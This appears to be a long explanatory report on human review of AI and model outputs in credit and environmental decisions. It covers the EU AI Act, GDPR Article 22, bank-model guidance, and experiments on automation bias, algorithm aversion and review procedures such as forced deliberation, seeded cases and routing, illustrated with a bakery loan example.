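"No history of flooding" presents a lack of records as evidence of safety. Seven dry years are weak evidence, because a site with a 3 percent annual chance of flooding would have an 81 percent chance of going seven years without a flood. The checkable paragraph states who reported the dry years and when they began, and lists the documents that don't mention the wall. The underwriter needs that list to know where to look, because a model can wrongly report that information is missing, as Codex did with Home Depot's sales.

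The persuasive paragraph also includes agreement with "your view", which adds no evidence and may make the underwriter less inclined to question the rest. The checkable paragraph has the best argument against the recommendation in its place. Models can easily generate such arguments, as the chatbot did for both funds, and an underwriter can abandon a sound decision because of one. This one is based on a log entry that the underwriter can read. Greubel and colleagues did not show investors both arguments side by side, so their experiment did not test whether doing so would improve investors' choices.

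The condition at the end gives the underwriter the next step and the result that would change the decision. The checkable paragraph takes longer to read, and its page references could be false. The underwriter should at least look at page 4 of the survey and entry 14 of the log before relying on either.

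## What laws and supervisors require of human review

The main European, American and British rules on human review describe who must be able to overrule a system, and sometimes what that person should understand about it. None sets a share of the system's errors that the reviewer must catch. An underwriter who looks up a page in a survey does more than most rules on human review require.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

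The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as banks, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

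The awareness that Article 14 requires is a weak standard, because the students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A developer might try to satisfy the article with a warning on the screen, without measuring the over-reliance rate. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite error, although officers who reject good advice can do as much damage. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find in *Better together?* that the Act has no provisions on how an organisation should arrange its oversight or how long oversight should last. They also warn that explanations and transparency can themselves lead to over-reliance.

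The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning individuals, not companies. The bank's scoring system is therefore high-risk if the bakery's owner is a sole trader. If the bakery is a limited company, the system probably isn't high-risk unless the bank also uses it to score the owner, for instance as a guarantor.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act generally exempts systems in use before the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A bank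 could therefore keep an old scoring model for years without meeting Article 14.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

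Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign every refusal. The guidelines require the employee's involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

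In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to lend. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the decision was the bank's. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no remedy, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

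A loan officer's signature is therefore no longer enough to show that a person made the decision. But the court gave no threshold for "draws strongly", and a high agreement rate doesn't show how much the score influenced decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If officers who never saw the scores would have refused 93 of them, the score changed very little. If they would have refused only 60, it changed the outcome in about a third of the cases. A bank could measure this effect by hiding the score on randomly chosen files, as the Dane County researchers did with bail recommendations, although the judgment doesn't require such a test.

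### Guidance on bank models

American guidance on bank models became looser on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that had been the main text since 2011. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

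The new guidance describes "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who have enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. Effective challenge applies to the model rather than to individual loans, so an officer who doubts the bakery's 9 percent score isn't performing it. The OCC withdrew the advice on counting overrides on the day the new guidance came out, and the guidance has no rules on overrides to replace it. It does recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, which it says helps to evaluate any expert judgement built into the model's design. A bank could sensibly compare its officers' overrides with real outcomes too.

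The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers the kind of model that produced the bakery's score but not a language model that writes the credit memo. Examiners have other material on such systems. A separate OCC (2026) framework covers banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. One component deals with "human-in-the-loop" controls, where a person normally approves each decision, and "human-on-the-loop" controls, where a person monitors the system and can step in. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, including many that are too small for the federal guidance. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that state examiners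 may use.

In Britain the main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. A senior manager must take responsibility for how the bank manages its models. The statement also calls for independent review of "post-model adjustments", which include overrides of a model's output. In this respect it goes further than the American text. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' February discussion of how to apply SS1/23 to language models, their prompts and the documents they retrieve.

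### Environmental decisions inside and outside the rules

These rules reach few of the environmental decisions in which experts review a model's output.

| Decision | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | Bank-model guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to an individual or sole trader | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, if a score largely decides it | Yes, at larger banks |
| Loan to a company | No | No | Yes, at larger banks |
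| Bank's estimate of climate losses | No | No | Yes, at larger banks |
| Flood cover for a family home | No | Possibly | No |
| Safety system for a public water supply | Yes, from December 2027 | No | No |
| Flood or avalanche warning | No | No | No |
| Emissions permit for a factory | No | No | No |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for property insurance, so an insurer can use AI to price a flood policy without meeting the human oversight requirements in Article 14. The Act requires developers to report serious harm to the environment, but only if a high-risk system caused it.

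Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person whose data the system processes. A self-employed haulier in Romania could probably invoke it if software alone refused a timber permit. Villagers who lose their forest because the software passed an illegal load could not invoke it, and neither could people who live beside a factory with a faulty permit, since those decisions were not about them.

Any duty to review these decisions must come from the law of the field or from the agency itself. The US Interior Department, for example, has an order requiring a "human-in-the-loop". The M7 guideline on drug impurities is stricter, because it requires a toxicologist who overturns a prediction to give a rationale.

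### The Commission's experiment

The AI Act and the GDPR both rest on the assumption that a person in the process can correct the system's errors. The European Commission's research centre tested this assumption with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The professionals chose between applicants for simulated jobs and loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

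The applicants were 528 members of the public who had taken part in two tasks in February 2023. In the lending task, each received 100 points, worth €4.30, and invested them in a project that always returned 300. They could then give the lender from 0 to 300 points, and gave 108 on average. In the job task, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of prediction model. The "generic" models used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the generic lending model was 91.7 percent accurate and the fair one 84.5 percent. The generic models strongly favoured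 men and slightly favoured Germans.

Each of the 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so people using the generic AI could see that it gave men extra marks for being men. The researchers also warned these users that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had given back, and human resources staff earned 4 points for each sum that one of the people they hired had solved correctly. On average, bankers received €4.40 and human resources staff received €6.00.

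| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points returned by the borrowers whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points if bankers had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the people whom staff hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums if staff had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and neither AI improved their results. Even when the AI preferred one applicant by the widest margin, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. However, the AI's advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same applicants.

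The professionals had biases of their own. Without AI, they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 percent of the time. By the study's estimates, German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44 percent of the time, while Italian professionals had almost no preference.

The fair AI removed the preference for women, a shift of roughly 4 percentage points. The generic AI also moved choices towards men. Gaudeul and colleagues report in their summary and the conference paper that it produced discrimination against women, but their detailed results describe a smaller overall bias against men, with a bias against women among male professionals. The findings on nationality are clearer. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals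 who used it still preferred Germans.

The professionals rejected much of the generic AI's advice but still picked up some of its bias. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are filtering out the bad advice. Asking the professionals would not have revealed the problem either, because those with the generic AI rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, and people who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

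The experiment compared people with AI to people without it, but did not test the AI deciding alone. The generic AI alone would presumably have favoured men far more strongly than the professionals did, so their review reduced its discrimination, just as it reduced its accuracy. With the fair AI, the same freedom to disagree allowed the German professionals' preference for Germans to affect decisions again. Whether review reduces discrimination thus depends on whether the model or the reviewer is more biased.

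The task also differed from real lending. Every borrower had 300 points, so anyone could repay, and the amount they gave back measured generosity more than creditworthiness. The professionals could not talk to anyone, and the "interview score" came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Bankers with real accounts and a real interview should do better than chance. They might also take more care to avoid discrimination if their employer could be sued. However, the 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

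### Whether a duty to review can do harm

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. He argued that a duty to review gives false reassurance because the evidence shows that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. A government agency can win public acceptance of a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it, then blame that person when the system fails.

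Green would reverse the burden of proof, requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine both before the agency went ahead. For example, an environmental agency that wanted software to screen permits would need results from its own reviewers as well as a description of their duties. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues for continuously assessing whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave the people affected worse off.

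Corrêa and colleagues give two reasons for human review besides catching errors. One is accountability. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or make it pay compensation, and someone else has to answer for its decisions. The other is empathy, meaning the ability to consider a person's circumstances.

The accountability argument holds only to the extent that the reviewer has actual control. A loan officer with ninety files to clear in an eight-hour day has about five minutes for each. Making that officer answerable for every loan blames someone who could not have prevented most of the errors. It would be better to hold the manager who set the workload accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a failure and protect the system.

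The right to contest a decision answers Green's objection better, because applicants can submit new evidence. The bakery's owner could contest a refusal and send the plumber's invoice, which neither the model nor the first reviewer had. But the right helps only the people who use it. If a bank wrongly refuses 30 applicants and 10 of them complain, 20 wrongful refusals remain even if the bank corrects all 10. And no applicant will contest the approval of a loan or permit that the system should have refused. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against routine sign-offs than against appeals, and lawmakers who treat the two as the same safeguard will overestimate the protection that sign-offs provide.

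### Doubts among financial supervisors

By 2026 some financial supervisors shared part of Green's scepticism. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board doubted whether checking individual outputs of generative AI was an adequate control. They thought it more important that a firm remain accountable for the whole process. The Board had taken a related position in 2010, when it asked banks not to follow credit ratings mechanically.

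The volume of output is one reason to doubt human review. If a bank's AI agents produce 10,000 outputs a day and each takes three minutes to check, the bank needs more than 60 full-time reviewers. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants also thought that validating models in the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would not be sustainable as these systems spread. The participants' firms would save money if supervisors relaxed their expectations, but the staffing estimate does not depend on their views.

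Accountability for the whole process can be vague. Ropes & Gray reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, does not intend to write rules specific to AI and expects firms to use existing frameworks. In November 2026, the lawyer David Rundle said the regulator's newly published findings about good practice reveal little about what it expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). A senior manager may know they are responsible without knowing what error rate the regulator would consider too high.

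### The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, is more concrete. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out what an organisation, its system and its reviewers each need. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises some of these conditions, including reviewers' power to override the system without fear of repercussions. The table pairs the main conditions with ways the bakery's bank might fail to meet them.

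| Condition | How a bank could fall short |
|---|---|
| Enough time and fair working conditions | The officer has ninety files to clear by evening |
| Freedom to override without repercussions | Managers question bad loans only when the officer overrode the model |
| Access to the relevant information | The screen shows "refuse" but not the interview notes |
| Training and expertise | The officer doesn't know that the data omit temporary closures |
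| Suitable intentions | The officer's bonus depends on the number of loans approved |
| No use of the reviewer as a scapegoat | The bank blames the officer for a fault in the model |

The EDPS also asks for explainable decisions, although it lists as a flawed assumption the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. Both positions can hold if explanations are necessary for oversight but not enough, which is consistent with the mixed results from experiments on explanations.

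The paper's most useful contribution is the EDPS's definition of "effective" oversight, which must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Of the two loan officers compared earlier, Reviewer A added to the model's errors and Reviewer B reduced them. If all errors are equally harmful, only B's review was effective, even though both reviewers could have had the time, training and authority that the EDPS recommends and that Article 26 of the AI Act partly requires. The paper is not a legal interpretation, however, and the EDPS does not supervise banks.

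## Which review procedures reduce misplaced reliance

The EDPS recommends that review improve outcomes, and a bank can pursue this by changing how its officers work as well as what their screens show. Most tests of such procedures have used students or online workers. Ziadeh and Knoche found much weaker automation bias among experts doing their own jobs, so a procedure may help bankers less than it helps students.

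### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they decide. Doctors and pilots used checklists and pauses for this purpose long before AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 American online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

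Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced deliberation reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 percent, and the three versions worked about equally well. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because it rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but fell about 5 points on the rest. By subtraction, when the AI was right, people who had to deliberate were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. With a model that is wrong on only 8 percent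 of files, the same changes would reduce overall accuracy by about 3 points. The 5-point loss may be due to chance, but a bank has good reason to test the procedure on correct outputs too.

People also found the forced designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a bank shouldn't choose a procedure by asking its officers which they prefer. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

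For a bank, recording a decision first is the most useful of the three versions, because it also shows how the score changed the officer's decision. Swiss avalanche forecasters similarly make separate proposals before their discussion. The main drawback is the time the officer needs to do a full review without the model's help. An officer in a hurry can defeat the procedure by entering a token answer and waiting for the score. The bank should therefore use it only for large or difficult loans, where the officer has time to do it properly.

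### Withholding an uncertain output

A bank can also hide the score on files where the model's estimate is least certain. The closest test is Buçinca's study, but its participants used a button to choose whether to see the suggestion, regardless of how certain it was.

Hiding a model's least certain scores from officers can make decisions worse, even if officers make fewer errors than the model without them, because an uncertain score may still contain useful information. Suppose a model is wrong on 80 of 1,000 files, and 50 of those errors are among the 200 files with the least certain scores. If officers who can't see these scores are right on 80 percent of the 200 files, they make 40 errors, 10 fewer than the model. If officers who can see them are right on 82 percent, they make 36 errors, so hiding the scores leads to four more errors.

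Withholding unreliable scores does not fix the 30 errors among the other 800 files. Officers may become less careful with those files, because the scores they still see are right 96 percent of the time. When a score is withheld, the screen should show that the model has no reliable estimate, as toxicity models do for chemicals outside their domain, so that nobody takes a blank space as a sign of low risk.

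### Holding reviewers accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

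Professionals may respond less to accountability than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more, but they may have been more careful people. A loan officer whose name is on every decision is probably more like the pilots than the students, so another reminder of responsibility may add little.

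In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz report six experiments with 1,370 people. In one, participants checked four social media posts that an AI had written for a clothes shop. Two contained false claims, such as that the shop was open 24 hours a day. Some participants had to check thoroughly, justify their decisions and send the posts to a manager, while others only had to do a basic check. People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the false posts. However, the results show no clear overall link between feeling accountable and rejecting the false posts, so the experiment supports accountability less strongly than its conclusions suggest.

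Le and Kunz also found that complacency was less strongly linked to commission errors when people had to answer for results instead of for following a process. This is plausible, because an officer can complete a checklist without thinking about the loan. Results may take two years to arrive, but a bank can use officers' accuracy on seeded cases in the meantime. It should count wrongly accepted outputs as well as wrong overrides.

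### Training with real failures

Telling people to be careful often fails to reduce misplaced reliance. Skitka had 144 students do the flight-monitoring task, alone or in pairs, with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of them. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those who also learned about omission and commission errors followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no detectable difference.

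Even the best-trained group followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if training can reduce the bias but not remove it.

Experiencing an aid's failures may reduce misplaced reliance more than hearing about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two of the ten faults during training.

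In the test that followed, the aid first worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid next missed a fault, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so the first group had learned almost as much from one failure during the test as the second group had from training. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference at the first missed fault is large.

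The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

A bank's training should therefore include some files with a wrong score and others where the model failed to flag a problem, such as a missing liability. This takes a few hours per officer, plus the work of preparing realistic files. The spacecraft test took place on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months. The bank will probably need to repeat the training.

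### A second reviewer

In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. Both members of a pair watched the same screen, and one also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they were hardly independent. A manager who countersigns a loan after seeing the score and the officer's approval is also hardly independent.

An independent second reviewer can catch more errors but can also introduce more. Suppose two officers independently catch half of a model's 80 errors each, and each wrongly overrides 4 percent of its 920 correct outputs. One officer alone would leave 40 errors and introduce 37, for a total of 77. If either officer can override the model, they would leave only 20 but introduce 72, for a total of 92, so the second officer doubles the review work and increases the total number of errors. The officers need to discuss the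 roughly 110 files on which they disagree and resolve them well.

Breast screening offers a cheaper arrangement. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI was no worse at detecting cancer than two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Images with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them.

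A bank could have one officer decide without seeing the model's score, then send the file to a colleague only if the officer and the model disagree. This would miss errors that both make. It would also work less well if they rely on the same incomplete record.

### Written reasons and seeded cases

Asking officers for a written reason whether they accept or override an output stops acceptance from being the easier choice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reviews research suggesting that having to give reasons can reduce over-reliance. In the experiments above, however, researchers combined this requirement with others, so its separate effect is unclear.

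Writing reasons for 200 files a day takes almost seven hours at two minutes per file. Officers under pressure will also write "score consistent with accounts" on everything, or paste in text from a language model. A better form has the officer name one record they checked and one fact that would have changed the decision. For the bakery, these could be the monthly accounts and a plumber's invoice.

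Seeded cases can help keep officers alert as well as measure their accuracy. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about workers who stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. The spacecraft students became much more watchful after one missed alarm, which suggests a seeded error could have a similar effect if the officer learns about it soon afterwards. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often also followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44).

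That correlation doesn't show that seeding more errors would help. Students already believed that only about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94 percent were, and most still followed wrong ones. Too many seeded errors could also teach officers to reject good scores. If the seeded files look artificial, officers will learn to recognise them and check the rest less carefully.

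### Sending only some cases to people

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes how German banks sort applications with a traffic-light system. Green means approval and red means refusal. Yellow means the result is unclear, so a risk analyst reviews the file and decides. Front-desk staff can see the scores but generally can't change a clear result. Most of the systems follow fixed if-then rules, although some employees didn't know whether theirs used rules or AI.

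Letting the system decide green and red files gives analysts more time for the files where their judgement is most likely to matter. It fails when the system is confident but wrong, because no analyst checks the files it has decided. One adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker suggested processing the application manually. They got that review because the adviser asked a colleague. HIIG relied on interviews and gives no error rates, so its study doesn't show how many similar applicants the system refused.

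ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a similar approach to credit card applications, in which people review those at certain risk thresholds or check a sample of the algorithm's decisions. The sample is essential because it is the only regular check on applications that the system treats as clear.

The best test of routing is the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 percent of the images went to a single reader. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44 percent and false alarms did not rise significantly.

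Researchers count the cancers that appear between screenings because finding more cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12 percent fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the lighter workload did harm.

MASAI supports giving more attention to high-risk cases, but not removing human review from the rest, because a radiologist still read every image. The AI also helped radiologists read the images, so the trial doesn't separate the benefit of that help from the benefit of routing cases by risk. A bank can't count its wrongful refusals the way a screening trial can count missed cancers, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

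### Limiting the caseload

A limit on the number of files gives officers time to use the other procedures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to having several tasks at once, so a limit should also account for phone calls and other duties. In one of Le and Kunz's experiments, low accountability led to more complacency when the work was complex and the workload heavy.

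Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure alone increases automation bias, and suggest that the effect depends on the task. No study here gives a safe number of loan files per day. A bank can look for one by comparing how many seeded errors its officers catch on busy and quiet days. A daily limit requires more staff or a longer queue, and it fails if managers quietly suspend it whenever the queue grows, which is when officers most need it.

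### Whether experts lose skill

All these procedures assume that reviewers can still judge a case without the model. The clinical evidence on this assumption comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

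This fall is worrying, but the study had no comparison group. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have performed worse during that period for some other reason.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

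| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more with AI. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, which is almost as large as the fall in Poland. In addition, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

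AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors, and those who had trained with AI did better. With so few doctors, individual talent could explain the result.

These studies give lenders and environmental agencies a reason to watch for skill loss, but they don't show how much to expect. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill that doctors practise many times a day. A loan officer who has a risk score but still interviews every applicant keeps practising interviews, but may gradually lose the ability to estimate risk from accounts. Flood forecasters could also lose their skill at forecasting the effects of rare storms.

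A bank can guard against officers losing their skill by hiding the model's score on a few random files each week. This keeps officers in practice and lets the bank check whether their unaided decisions get worse. To measure the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define, the bank should also withhold the score from a small group of officers when it first introduces the model.

### Two plans for 200 cases a day

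Suppose a bank has five reviewers and receives 200 applications a day. In Plan A, the reviewers check all of them. In Plan B, they check the 40 applications closest to the cut-off (one fifth of the total) and a random 20 of the other 160, and the model decides the remaining 140. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- Each reviewer has six hours a day for files, which gives the team 1,800 minutes.
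- The model is wrong on 16 of the 200 files, and 10 of these errors are among the 40 closest to the cut-off.
- A reviewer catches 40 percent of errors in a short review and 70 percent in a long one, and wrongly overrides 3 percent of correct outputs in both.

The catch rates are only illustrations, and a bank would have to measure its own with seeded cases.

| Daily average | Plan A: review all | Plan B: review 60 |
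|---|---|---|
| Files per reviewer | 40 | 12 |
| Minutes per file | 9 | 30 |
| Model's errors caught | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Errors missed by a reviewer | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Errors in files nobody reviewed | 0 | 5.3 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Final errors | 15.1 | 10.0 |

Under Plan A, reviewers look at every file but hardly improve on the model's 16 errors. They mostly miss errors that take more than nine minutes to find, such as those that require a call to a supplier. Under Plan B, reviewers catch slightly more errors, but nearly four-fifths of the plan's advantage over Plan A comes from changing fewer correct outputs. Most of the errors they miss are in the 140 files that nobody opens. In those cases, the model's score was wrong but far from the cut-off.

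The choice depends on whether the model's errors cluster near the cut-off. If they were spread evenly over the 200 files, Plan B would catch only 3.4 of them, about half as many as Plan A. It would still leave slightly fewer final errors (14.3), because it would wrongly override fewer correct outputs. But if missing an error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, as it might with a pollution permit, Plan A would then be better.

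The bank can use the random sample to check whether the assumptions hold or the errors are evenly spread. Over 20 working days, the sample covers 400 files, which should contain about 15 errors in the first case and 32 in the second. Reviewers would find about 10 and 22 of them, respectively. For a refused loan, though, an "error" is only the reviewer's opinion.

Plan B also allows time for a second opinion. The reviewers would make about nine overrides a day. If a colleague spent 20 minutes checking each one, the checks would take 180 minutes a day and leave 27 minutes for each first review. They would catch some wrong overrides but none of the errors that the first reviewer accepted.

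Under Plan B the bakery's application would go to a reviewer, because its 9 percent risk is close to the 9.1 percent cut-off. The reviewer would have time to call the plumber. But if the burst pipe had raised the estimate to 25 percent, the loan would probably have been refused automatically, with only a one-in-eight chance that anyone opened the file. Front-desk staff and applicants therefore need a way to request a review, as the German adviser did for the parents on leave.
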